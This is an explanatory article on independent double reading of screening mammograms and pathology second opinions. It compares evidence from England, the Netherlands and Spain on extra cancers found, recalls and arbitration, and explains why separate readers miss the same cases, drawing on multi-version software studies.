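# Independent double reading and second opinions: how much a second reader catches, and what knowing the first verdict costs

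## What a second reader is for and how the work is scored

Double reading means that two people examine the same case and each give a verdict. Many European breast screening programmes do this for every woman they screen. Pathologists do it for some biopsies, and banks do something similar when one employee enters a payment and another approves it. The second person may notice something the first missed, but may also add false alarms. How often each happens depends on how the double reading is arranged.

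### One mammogram's path

The National Health Service (NHS) in England invites women for breast screening every three years, from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. A mammographer takes two X-ray images of each breast. Under the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Breast screening pathway requirements*, two people read every examination. The first reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, looks for signs of cancer and records whether the woman should come back for further tests. The second reader does the same with the same images.

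If both readers pass the images, the woman gets a letter within two weeks and her next invitation in three years. If both see an abnormality, the service normally calls her back, which is known as recall. If only one sees an abnormality, the reading is discordant, and services handle it differently. Some recall every such woman, as PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) explains, while others send the case to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel decides.

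A recalled woman does not yet have a diagnosis. The service offers her an appointment within three weeks of the screen, where the clinic's staff examine her, take more images and do a needle biopsy if they need tissue. A team from several disciplines discusses any biopsy result and agrees on what it means. If there is no biopsy, a second assessor reviews the case where possible before she goes back to routine screening.

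If a woman develops an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, the screening service audits its reading of the earlier mammogram. NHS Breast Screening Programme guidance requires at least two reviewers to look at that mammogram separately, before they see the later images that show the cancer. They put the case in the worst category, "unsatisfactory", only if all of them would have recalled the woman and the cancer was obvious.

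Two readers, with an arbiter for disagreements, are standard in Europe, while one reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* conditionally recommend two readers, based on evidence of moderate certainty.

### What the second check is meant to achieve

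Institutions add a second person to find what the first missed, to remove false alarms, to deter dishonesty, or to share responsibility. One arrangement can serve several of these aims, but rarely all of them equally well.

In radiology, a second reader's main purpose is to find missed cancers. In the 2019 assessment behind its recommendation, the European Commission described double reading as a way to make mammography more sensitive. It also noted that a programme that recalls every woman whom either reader flags will call back more healthy women. Arbitration exists to limit these extra recalls. An arbitrator who handles only discordant readings never sees a mammogram that both readers passed, and so cannot find a cancer that both overlooked. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) likewise concludes that an arbitrator cannot raise sensitivity but can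 reduce recalls. Arbitrators also occasionally dismiss a correct flag.

Pathologists examine tissue under the microscope, and their reports often decide the treatment. Wrongly diagnosing cancer can do as much damage as missing it, so a second opinion has to guard against both errors. It also has to deal with honest disagreement. *Quality assurance in histopathology and cytopathology reporting practice* (Helliwell and Allen, 2009), guidance for Britain's Royal College of Pathologists, treats a report as an opinion with a subjective element, on which competent colleagues may legitimately differ. The main purpose of a second opinion in pathology is therefore to get a doubtful diagnosis right.

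The second purpose of consulting a colleague in pathology is to share responsibility, within limits. Helliwell and Allen encourage pathologists to record which colleagues they consulted, if those colleagues agree to be named, but insist that one identifiable person answer for the report. Not every pathologist wants more checking. In *Pathologists can get it right the first time*, Varma, McCluggage and colleagues accept second opinions for difficult cases but argue that routine review is poor value and could even increase the risk of error.

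In finance, the concern is that the first person may be dishonest. An employee might deliberately pay a false invoice into a private account, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer was trying to find it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* warns that fraud and abuse are easier where a bank does not separate and rotate duties, though it adds that no single control is enough. The usual remedy is four-eyes control, which requires a second person to approve a transaction. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citigroup, calls the person who creates the request the "maker" and the person who approves it the "checker".

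Kayhan also expects the checker to catch ordinary mistakes, so the aims overlap. Deterrence is still the distinctive aim, and it works before the checker looks at anything, because an employee who knows that a colleague must approve the payment has to deceive or recruit that colleague. This makes approval rules hard to score, since a rule that deters more theft leaves fewer thefts for the checker to catch.

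### Scoring the verdicts

Screening is easier to score, because we eventually learn the right answer in most cases. Suppose one reader, working alone, has read the mammograms of 1,000 women. The figures below are invented, but the number of cancers is realistic. According to the NHS Breast Screening Programme, screening in England finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more have an interval cancer.

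| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalled | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Not recalled | 3 | 952 | 955 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, here 9 of 12, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader passes, here 952 of 988, or about 96.4%. Both measure how often the reader is right, given whether the woman has cancer.

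Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, here 9 of 45, or 20%. The recall rate is the share of all screened women who are recalled, here 45 in 1,000, or 4.5%. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, here 9.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a nearly useless score when the disease is rare. This reader judged 961 of 1,000 women correctly, but a reader who recalled nobody would have judged 988 correctly while finding no cancers.

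Suppose a second reader is added and the programme recalls any woman whom either reader flags. The second reader flags ten women whom the first one passed, and one of the ten has cancer. The detection rate rises from 9 to 10 per 1,000 and sensitivity from 75% to about 83%. The recall rate also rises, from 4.5% to 5.5%, while specificity falls to about 95.4% and positive predictive value to about 18%. All of these changes come from the same ten women. Whether the second reader is worth adding depends on how one weighs an earlier diagnosis for one of them against needless worry and tests for the other nine, and no measure in the table can settle that. Reporting only the extra cancers, or only the extra recalls, therefore leaves out half of the result.

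Some of the measures are also hard to compare between populations. Positive predictive value, for example, depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the first reader worked in a clinic where 120 of every 1,000 women have cancer, their positive predictive value would rise from 20% to about 74%, even though their sensitivity and specificity were unchanged.

Sensitivity has a different weakness, in the bottom row of the table. Recalled women get further tests, so the programme soon learns which of them have cancer. Women who are not recalled get no such tests, so the programme learns of a missed cancer only when it appears later. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, therefore calculate programme sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, which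 appear before the next screen. The result depends on the time between screens. Dutch women are screened every two years and English women every three, so an English programme has an extra year in which interval cancers can lower its measured sensitivity.

The NHS Breast Screening Programme estimates that about 80% of women with interval cancers had no visible cancer on the earlier mammogram. Another 13% had signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them. Only about 7% had a cancer that most readers would have caught, or roughly one woman in every 5,000 screened. Programme sensitivity counts all of these cancers as misses, so it understates how well the readers detected cancers that were visible.

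The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* directs services to examine positive predictive value together with recall and cancer detection, because each measure can mislead by itself. According to the guidance, detection is a substitute measure, used because the programme aims to reduce deaths from breast cancer but figures on deaths arrive too late to guide how it is run.

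### Blinded reading and independent errors

In blinded reading, the second reader forms a verdict without knowing the first reader's, whereas in non-blinded reading the first verdict is visible. Both are procedures that a manager can order and a computer system can enforce. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes how English screening software enforces blinding by showing the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

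Two readers' errors are independent if one reader missing a cancer doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. Suppose each reader would miss 3 of the 12 cancers in the table, or a quarter of them. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given cancer is a quarter of a quarter, or one in sixteen, so on average the pair will miss fewer than one of the 12. If both miss the same 3 cancers, the pair misses as many as either reader would alone.

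We cannot use blinding to tell which of these two situations we are in. It stops the second reader from copying the first, but both look at the same images, so both will miss a cancer that the images do not show.

Papers use "independent" in several senses. Coolen and colleagues use it as a synonym for *non-blinded* double reading, the opposite of what most people would guess. Cooper and colleagues write that two readers assessed the mammograms independently, yet the second reader was blinded for only 34.2% of the women in their data. The European Commission treats independence and blinding as separate properties and allows for reading that is "independent or dependent, blinded or not". The only safe way to know what the second reader could see is to check the paper's methods section.

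Readers described as "blinded" may still have access to another opinion. In the Dutch programme that Coolen and colleagues studied, neither radiologist knew the other's verdict, but both could see whether the mammographer who took the images would have recalled the woman. In England, second readers could in principle find the first verdict in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think few had the time.

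### The choices in setting up a second check

Anyone who sets up a second check has to decide five things, whether or not they notice themselves deciding.

- Which cases get a second look? English breast screening covers every mammogram. Helliwell and Allen prefer local rules for pathology, and doubt that reviewing every new cancer diagnosis is worthwhile, since some of those diagnoses may contain very few errors. In some settings, they suggest, the biopsies reported as free of cancer deserve the review more.
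- Who does the second reading? It could be a colleague of equal standing, someone more experienced or a specialist. The European Commission suggests that mammogram readers handle between 3,500 and 11,000 examinations a year. Public Health England asks arbitrators for over 5,000 a year, more than two years in breast screening, and regular work in the assessment clinic, where they learn how recalled women's cases turn out.
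- What does the second reader see? The first verdict is the most contested item, but earlier images, the patient's history and the first reader's reasons also matter. In pathology, Helliwell and Allen note, a "double report" can mean anything from a quick look at a few slides to a full review of the case, with or without knowledge of the first diagnosis. They advise departments to put in writing which one they mean.
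- How are disagreements settled? The options include acting on either reader's flag, asking a third person, and having the two readers talk until they agree. A pathology report that sets out several opinions should, in Helliwell and Allen's view, either reach a clear conclusion or explain how to reach one.
- How will anyone know whether it works? A screening service can compare recalls and cancers with and without the second reader's flags. Bank supervisors inspect the control itself: according to the OCC's *Internal Control*, a handbook from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, examiners assess a bank's controls in every supervisory cycle and test them when necessary. The screening comparison has a catch, which Coolen and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. A first reader who knows that someone else will look at the same images may read differently from one who works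 alone, so the first half of a double reading is an imperfect guide to what single reading would have achieved.

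## How much a second reader adds in breast screening, and how the rule for disagreements changes it

With a second reader, a breast screening programme finds roughly a tenth more cancers. Whether it also calls back more healthy women depends largely on how it handles disagreements between the two readers. English centres send disagreements to arbitration, while one Dutch region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged.

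### England: more cancers and fewer recalls

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), by a team under Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, covers 805,206 women, using one year of routine records from 33 English centres. The data come from CO-OPS, a trial of whether the order in which readers work through a batch of mammograms affects their performance. Because the team knew each reader's decision, whom the centre recalled and what the follow-up tests found, they could compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if the first reader's verdict had stood.

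The first reader wanted to recall 38,295 women (4.76%), and at least one of the two readers flagged 49,857 (6.19%). After arbitration, the centres recalled 32,863 (4.08%), fewer than the first reader alone would have recalled. Arbitration must therefore have returned to routine screening at least 5,432 women whom the first reader had wanted to recall.

The centres found 7,055 cancers, of which the second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%). That is one extra cancer for every 1,284 second readings. Of the women recalled after arbitration, 21% had cancer, compared with 17% of those the first reader flagged.

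These figures make arbitration look slightly better than it is. If the first reader flagged a cancer and the arbitrators dismissed it, the woman had no further tests and her cancer is not among the 7,055, although a first reader working alone would have found it. The true gain over one reader is therefore 627 minus the unknown number of cancers dismissed this way.

The 627 extra cancers were, on average, less advanced than those the first reader flagged. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, made up 30.5% of the extra cancers, compared with 22.0% of the first reader's. The extra invasive cancers averaged 14.2 mm across instead of 16.7 mm and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. They also tended to be of lower grade, meaning that the cells looked less abnormal and would probably grow more slowly. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve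 breast cancer screening?* that 32.3% of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade and 14.9% of the highest, compared with 24.7% and 20.9% of the first reader's.

The English results average over centres with different procedures. According to Yee, 12 of the 33 centres hid the first verdict from the second reader. Eleven centres settled disagreements with a third reader and 22 with a group discussion.

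### The Netherlands: the price of one extra cancer

In the Dutch series that Coolen and colleagues followed, pairs drawn from 13 radiologists read 99,013 mammograms, with each reader blinded to the other's verdict. Under the region's either-reader rule, one flag was enough for a recall. The second reader's contribution is therefore easy to isolate, because no arbitrator decided whether a flag led to follow-up tests.

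The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer and 2,312 did not. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. Together they found 698 cancers and made 2,842 false recalls. The second reader raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women screened, and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%.

For each of the 82 extra cancers, there were about 1,200 second readings and 6.5 false recalls. According to the European Commission's 2019 assessment, reading a screening mammogram takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, so 1,200 readings take a radiologist between 11 and 16 hours. Of the 612 women whom only the second reader recalled, 422 needed only imaging and the other 190 had a biopsy. That is about 1.3 biopsies without cancer for each cancer found.

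Positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 21.0% with one reader and 19.7% with two, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the women recalled only because of the second reader, it was 13.4%. About three-quarters of these extra recalls were coded BI-RADS 0, compared with 62% of the first reader's recalls. Dutch readers use this code when a finding needs more imaging and has roughly a 7% chance of being cancer. Two readers are more likely to agree on an obvious tumour, so the second reader mostly adds subtle findings.

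As in England, the extra cancers were mostly early ones. Of the 82, 21 were DCIS and 61 were invasive. Of the invasive cancers, 53 measured 20 mm or less, but 11 had already spread to the lymph nodes. The only significant difference between the extra cancers and those the first reader found was grade. Among invasive cancers, 59% of the extra ones were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found.

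### The Spanish case against a second reader

Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, concluded that double reading did not appear to be cost-effective, though they called their results inconclusive. They studied 28,636 women in a Barcelona programme where two radiologists read each mammogram separately and settled disagreements by discussion or arbitration. The two readers found 148 cancers, and the first reader alone would have found 137. Adding the second reader cost €183,523, including all resulting costs, or €16,684 for each of the 11 extra cancers. With one reader, the average cost per cancer was €8,287.

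There are three reasons for caution about that conclusion, and one is statistical. Posso and colleagues found no significant difference between 137 and 148, but they tested the detection rates as if they came from separate groups of women. Both counts come from the same mammograms, so a paired test, such as the one Coolen and colleagues used, is better at detecting a difference. Posso and colleagues also acknowledge that their study may have been too small.

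Another problem is that the study measured cost per cancer found. Almost any search costs more per find as it becomes more thorough, so the last 11 cancers were always likely to cost more than the average of the first 137. Whether they were worth €16,684 each depends on what the women gained from an earlier diagnosis. Health economists usually measure this in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. Posso and colleagues did not estimate them and name this as a limitation.

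Third, the price was high more because the second reader found few extra cancers than because readers were expensive. Staff accounted for €132,311 of the Spanish programme's additional spending, or about €4.60 per woman screened. Coolen and colleagues reply that a screening examination in the Netherlands cost €66 in 2014, and that less than 10% of that went to the radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the second added less than €3.30. The two countries therefore paid broadly similar amounts for a second reading, but the Spanish programme needed about 2,600 second readings to find each extra cancer. At the Dutch rate, it would have found about 24 extra cancers instead of 11.

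Posso and colleagues suggest that in a mature programme one experienced radiologist may do as well as two. The rule for disagreements may also have contributed, since the Barcelona radiologists could persuade each other to drop a correct flag and the Dutch ones could not. The table compares the three programmes. For England and Spain, "one reader" means the first reader's share of the cancers the programme eventually found.

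| | England | Netherlands | Spain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 | 28,636 |
| Rule for disagreements | Arbitration or group discussion | Either-reader | Discussion, then arbitration |
| Cancers found by one reader | 6,428 | 616 | 137 |
| Cancers found by two | 7,055 | 698 | 148 |
| Second readings per extra cancer | 1,284 | 1,207 | 2,603 |
| False recalls per extra cancer | About 10 fewer | 6.5 more | 3 more |

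The Spanish study also tested using two readers only for women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for comparison. This would have found one more cancer than single reading, at a cost of €53,312, because ten of the 11 extra cancers found by double reading were in women who had attended before. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, found a similar pattern in Norway, where readers disagreed about 25% of the cancers in returning women and 20% of those in first-time attenders.

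### Three ways to settle a disagreement

The invented example from the previous section can also show how the rules work. The first reader flagged 45 of 1,000 women and found 9 of the 12 cancers. The second flagged ten women the first had passed, one of whom had cancer. Suppose the second reader also passes 15 of the first reader's 45, including one woman with cancer. The readers then agree on recalling 30 women, 8 with cancer, and disagree about 25, two with cancer. They both pass the remaining 945, including the last two women with cancer.

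Under the either-reader rule, the programme recalls all 55 women and finds 10 cancers. This keeps every correct flag from either reader, but also every false alarm.

Under arbitration, a third reader looks at the 25 disputed mammograms. Suppose this arbitrator recalls eight women, including both with cancer. The programme then recalls 38 women and finds the same 10 cancers with far fewer false alarms. If the arbitrator still recalls eight women but misses one of the two cancers, the programme finds nine, as many as the first reader would have found alone.

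| | Women recalled | Cancers found | False recalls | Readings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First reader alone | 45 | 9 | 36 | 1,000 |
| Either-reader rule | 55 | 10 | 45 | 2,000 |
| Arbitration, both cancers kept | 38 | 10 | 28 | 2,025 |
| Arbitration, one cancer dismissed | 38 | 9 | 29 | 2,025 |

One wrong dismissal can therefore undo the second reader's entire gain in cancers detected, although the programme would still have fewer false recalls than with one reader.

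The third way is consensus, in which the readers look at the disputed images together and try to agree. The arithmetic is the same as for arbitration, but the people deciding have already reached opposite verdicts. Each can point out what the other overlooked, or talk the other out of a well-founded suspicion. If they cannot agree, someone else has to decide.

In practice, programmes mix these methods. In Norway, each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a 2 or more, the two discuss the case, and if they still disagree, they consult a third radiologist. In Ireland, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*, three to five radiologists met every two weeks to review disagreements, and some of them had already read the mammograms. Cooper and colleagues report that 13 of the 46 English centres in the full CO-OPS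 trial used a third reader and 33 used a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged, to cut recalls further.

An older Dutch arrangement combined all three rules. *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) followed 65,779 women screened with film mammography. The two radiologists disagreed about 332 women and, after discussion, still disagreed about 183. A panel of three then reviewed those 183 cases and recalled a woman if any member thought it necessary. The panel recalled 89 women, 20 of whom had cancer.

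Arbitration adds few readings (25 on top of 2,000 in the example) and saves clinic appointments. The work it creates in a real programme depends on how readily readers flag mammograms. The Irish radiologists disagreed on 1.3% of mammograms, while the Spanish programme discussed or arbitrated 5.6%. In Norway, where a score of "probably benign" is enough to trigger a discussion, the radiologists discussed about 10%. According to the European Commission, a discussion, an arbitration or a recall assessment also takes longer than an ordinary reading.

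Few disputed cases turn out to be cancer. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, audited two screening rounds in Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire. Third readers arbitrated 5,635 cases and recalled 27% of the women. Of those recalled, 8.4% had cancer, or one cancer for every 44 arbitrations. Norway used a different procedure but had similar results. Radiologists there recalled 25% of the women about whom they had initially disagreed, and 7.9% of those recalled had cancer.

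The available evidence does not show that one method of settling disagreements is better than another. The European Commission's panel saw no difference in accuracy between consensus, arbitration and a combination of the two.

### Correct flags that arbitration discards

The best available way to estimate how many cancers arbitrators dismiss is to follow the dismissed women and count the cancers that appear later.

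Martiniussen and colleagues followed 487,118 Norwegian women screened between 2006 and 2017. Radiologists dismissed 30,242 of them after consensus discussions, including about 3,200 whom both readers had flagged. Of the dismissed women, 117 later had an interval cancer and another 277 had cancer detected at the next screening round. After adjustment for age and for whether it was a first screen, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high in dismissed women as in women whom both readers had passed, and the odds of a cancer at the next screen were 2.8 times as high.

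So at least some of the dismissed suspicions were probably right. The data cannot show how many, because the researchers analysed results by woman rather than by individual spot on the mammogram. Some of the 394 cancers may have arisen elsewhere in the breast or after the screening. Even if all of them had been visible, recalling every woman with a dismissed suspicion would have meant about 77 recalls for each cancer found earlier.

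Duijm and colleagues did check the location of later cancers. Among the 94 women whom their panel chose not to recall, the next screening round two years later found three cancers at the spot the readers had disagreed about. Recalling all 94 would have led to about 30 false recalls for each of those cancers, much worse than the 6.5 in the later Dutch series. This suggests that the panel was sorting the disputed cases fairly well.

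Arbitrating only the weaker suspicions may keep most of the benefit at less risk. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues examined a rule under which a third reader decides a disagreement only if the reader who wants a recall gave the mammogram the low-suspicion BI-RADS 0 code. If one reader considers the mammogram strongly suspicious, the woman is recalled whatever the other reader thinks. They found that this rule would lower the recall rate without lowering the detection rate or sensitivity.

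British screening services can check their own records against a target in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, updated in 2024. Cancers that only one of the two readers flagged should make up between 5% and 15% of all cancers detected. A figure outside that range may mean that a reader is missing too many cancers or that arbitrators are dismissing too many. The range does not transfer easily to other countries. In Norway the figure was 23%, but Norwegian radiologists count even a "probably benign" score as a flag. The Norwegian figure also isn't directly comparable with England's 8.9%, which covers only cancers that the second reader caught and the first missed.

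### Whether the extra cancers needed finding

All of these calculations count an extra cancer as a gain, but some women are treated for nothing because their cancer would never have troubled them in their lifetime. In *The benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, an independent review for the British government and Cancer Research UK, Marmot, Altman and colleagues (2013) regard this overdiagnosis as the major harm of screening.

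Second readers are open to this objection because the cancers most likely to be harmless, DCIS and small, low-grade tumours, are both more common among the extra cancers found in England and the Netherlands. In Spain, double reading increased the number of in situ cancers detected by a quarter, from 24 to 30, and the number of invasive ones by less than 5%. The English and Dutch researchers accept that some of their extra cancers may be overdiagnosed.

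However, the same features would also appear if second readers were catching dangerous cancers early, while the tumours were still small. Not all the extra cancers were mild, since 57% of the additional DCIS in Yee's breakdown of the English figures was high-grade. We cannot tell from a tumour's characteristics at diagnosis what it would have done if left untreated.

Interval cancers offer better evidence. Most are found because the woman notices something wrong, so these cancers mattered. If second readers found only harmless tumours, interval cancers would be as common with two readers as with one. The European Commission combined three studies, with 235,708 mammograms, and found 22% fewer interval cancers with double reading, or about 48 fewer per 100,000 mammograms. In a larger set of seven studies, double reading found about 37 more cancers per 100,000. If these figures are taken at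 face value, nearly all the extra cancers would soon have surfaced anyway, and few were overdiagnosed.

The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The two estimates come from different sets of studies, and the fall in interval cancers could plausibly be from 11 to 79 per 100,000. The Spanish study's figures, 16 interval cancers under double reading and 27 under single reading, are weak support because the 27 is the 16 that occurred plus the 11 cancers that the first reader would have missed. Nobody observed what would have happened to those 11 without a second reader. A substantial part of the extra cancers the second reader finds are probably worth finding, but the overdiagnosed share is unknown.

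### Whether the first reader behaves like a single reader

The English and Spanish studies share the weakness already noted in the Dutch one. Each uses first readers who are backed up by a colleague to represent readers who work alone, a limitation the English team warns policymakers about.

The bias could go in either direction. A first reader who relies on the second to catch mistakes may look less carefully and miss more. The studies would then overestimate how many extra cancers a second reader finds, because a radiologist working alone would have found some of them.

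Arbitration may also affect false alarms. When an arbitrator filters the flags, a first reader can be less selective than a radiologist working alone, knowing that a colleague will probably dismiss a doubtful case if it is nothing. The English first readers' recall rate of 4.76% may therefore be higher than it would be if they worked alone, and some of the fall to 4.08% may not be a real improvement on single reading. This doubt applies less to the Dutch readers, because each of their flags led straight to a recall.

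A comparison with programmes that actually used one reader would avoid the problem. England has the records for it, because its screening service added second readers over time. The POSTBOx study compares women whose mammograms had one reader with women whose mammograms had two. Veeva's *Patient outcomes from second film readers and test threshold relaxation* lists 13,094,122 participants. According to the University of Warwick's *Breast screening research at Warwick*, the researchers are linking screening records to cancer registrations and deaths. The study should also help with overdiagnosis, because it follows the women after screening. The Warwick page lists no results yet, and the researchers will still have to separate the effect of the second reader from everything else that changed in the same years.

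### The European recommendation

The European Commission conditionally recommends double reading, with consensus or arbitration when the readers disagree, so it does not endorse the plain either-reader rule that the Dutch region used. A conditional recommendation is the weaker of the guidelines' two grades, and the evidence is rated as moderate certainty, the second-highest of four levels.

In 2019, the European Commission's panel pooled three studies and estimated a sensitivity of 83% for two readers and 75% for one, or about one more cancer found per 1,000 women. Ten of the panel's 20 voting members called this benefit small, nine called it moderate and one abstained. Fifteen thought the balance of benefits and harms probably favoured double reading, and two others thought it clearly did.

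The panel's evidence on recalls was weaker. Its main estimate was 482 more recalls per 100,000 mammograms with double reading, but the range ran from 60 fewer to 1,085 more. The English cohort had about 680 fewer per 100,000, which is outside that range. Programmes evidently differ widely in how strictly they filter disagreements, so a single European average is a poor guide to what any one of them should expect.

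A reason the panel gave for not making the recommendation strong was that only one of its studies, from Spain, used digital mammography, while the others used film. The panel did not pool the English cohort or the Dutch series, which are both digital and much larger than the Spanish study. Including them would address that objection, but not the doubts about overdiagnosis and the safety net.

The panel judged that double reading always needs more resources, but that reading is probably a small part of a programme's total budget. It thought the case for a second reader was stronger where many readers see few mammograms and so have less experience, and it acknowledged that some places may not have enough readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that a shortage of radiologists has led ten Italian scientific societies to issue new guidelines under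 which software is used to select the mammograms that need a second radiologist, instead of having two read every one.

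## Why two separate readers miss the same cases

Some cancers are hard for almost everyone to see, so two readers tend to miss the same ones even if they never communicate. In the Dutch series, the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict but still missed two-thirds of the cancers the first reader had missed. If misses were purely a matter of luck, a second reader of equal skill would have caught most of them.

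### A formula that promises too much

As the first section explained, if two readers' errors are independent, their miss rates can simply be multiplied:

P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂

Each reader missed a quarter of the 12 invented cancers, so the formula gives a 6.25% chance that both miss the same one. Suppose that nine of the 12 cancers are fairly plain and three are faint, and that each reader has a 10% chance of missing a plain one and a 70% chance of missing a faint one. Each still misses a quarter on average. But the chance that both miss is 1% for a plain cancer and 49% for a faint one, which averages 13% across the 12, more than twice what the formula gives.

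The two readers in this example do not influence each other. A cancer that the first reader missed was probably faint, so the second reader misses 52% of those cancers, compared with 25% of all cancers.

The same reasoning works for any mixture of cases. Let m(x) be the chance that a reader picked at random misses case x. Two such readers both miss it with probability m(x)², and averaging over all the cases gives:

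P(both miss) = (mean of m)² + variance of m

The variance measures how much the cases differ in difficulty. In the example it is 0.0675, and adding it to the squared average of 0.0625 gives a joint miss rate of 0.13. Because a variance is never negative, this joint miss rate cannot be lower than the squared average, and the two are equal only if every case is equally hard.

The formula comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical programs, such as flight control software, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let m(x) stand for the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. They showed that multiplying the programs' failure rates to get the chance that they all fail together assumes that every input is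 equally difficult. A low average failure rate is no evidence that programs fail independently, because many of them may still fail on the same few inputs. In one illustration with invented difficulties, each program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes 17 when difficulty varies.

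In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs and checked the results against those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126.

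### How far the Dutch readers were from independent

The Dutch figures allow the same comparison for mammograms. Coolen and colleagues counted 866 cancers, 704 found by screening and 162 that appeared as interval cancers. Six of the 704 were found only because a supervising radiologist reviewed mammograms that the mammographer had flagged but both readers had passed, so both readers missed 168 cancers in all.

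| | Cancers | Share of 866 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found by the first reader | 616 | 71% |
| Missed by the first, found by the second | 82 | 9% |
| Missed by both | 168 | 19% |
| Missed by both if errors were independent | 72 | 8% |

The first reader missed 250 cancers, or 29%. The second reader caught 82 of them, but would have caught about 178 if both readers had missed cancers at the same rate and independently of each other.

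We can measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the two readers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same cancers. We subtract the joint miss rate expected under independence from the actual joint miss rate, then divide by m(1 − m), where m is a single reader's miss rate. Here that gives (0.194 − 0.083) / (0.289 × 0.711), or about 0.54.

This assumes that the second reader's overall miss rate was also 29%. That is plausible, since both readers came from the same group of 13 radiologists, but the published figures do not include how many of the first reader's 616 cancers the second reader missed. The correlation would be 0.62 if the second reader's miss rate was 25%, and 0.43 if it was 35%.

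Counting every interval cancer as a miss matters more, because many were not visible at screening. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis from Radboud University (Gommers, 2026), reports that reviewers in various studies could see 17% to 58% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram in hindsight, and judged that 14% to 35% had been missed. The next table repeats the calculation using only those shares of the 162 interval cancers.

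| Interval cancers counted as misses | Missed by one reader | Missed by both | Missed by both if independent | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 162 | 29% | 19% | 8% | 0.54 |
| 35% (57 cancers) | 19% | 8% | 4% | 0.30 |
| 14% (23 cancers) | 15% | 4% | 2% | 0.13 |

The lower correlations may be too low, because they leave out cancers that both readers missed and that were found only at the next screening round. Still, much of the 0.54 probably comes from cancers that no reader could have seen. The 0.54 is the relevant figure for a programme deciding whether to pay for a second reader, since a woman with an invisible cancer gains nothing from either reading. The lower correlations are a better guide to how much readers could improve, which matters when a programme is considering retraining them.

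### Where shared misses come from

An invisible cancer is the most difficult case, with an m(x) of 1. Gommers lists several reasons a cancer may not show: overlapping tissue hides it, the mammographer positioned the breast poorly, it lies outside the image, or it grew after the screen. Another view or a different kind of scan might help with the first three, but a second reading of the same images would not.

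Cancers are harder to see in dense breast tissue. Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues in the Netherlands had several readers examine the same 200 mammograms, 80 of which showed signs of cancer. A single reader found 68% of the cancers in non-dense breasts and 57% of those in dense ones. Density alone therefore causes some variance in m(x) in a programme that screens women with both kinds of breast.

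Both readers also expect to see very few cancers. Gommers notes that people are more likely to overlook something if it is rare, and that readers may notice an abnormality but wrongly take it for a harmless one. A second reader may catch an overlooked abnormality if they happen to search that area more carefully, but they are less likely to correct a misinterpretation if both readers learned the same rule for what is harmless.

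Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that people can have the same misconception without getting it from each other. Four of the programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds its numbers. At least two overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. The programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

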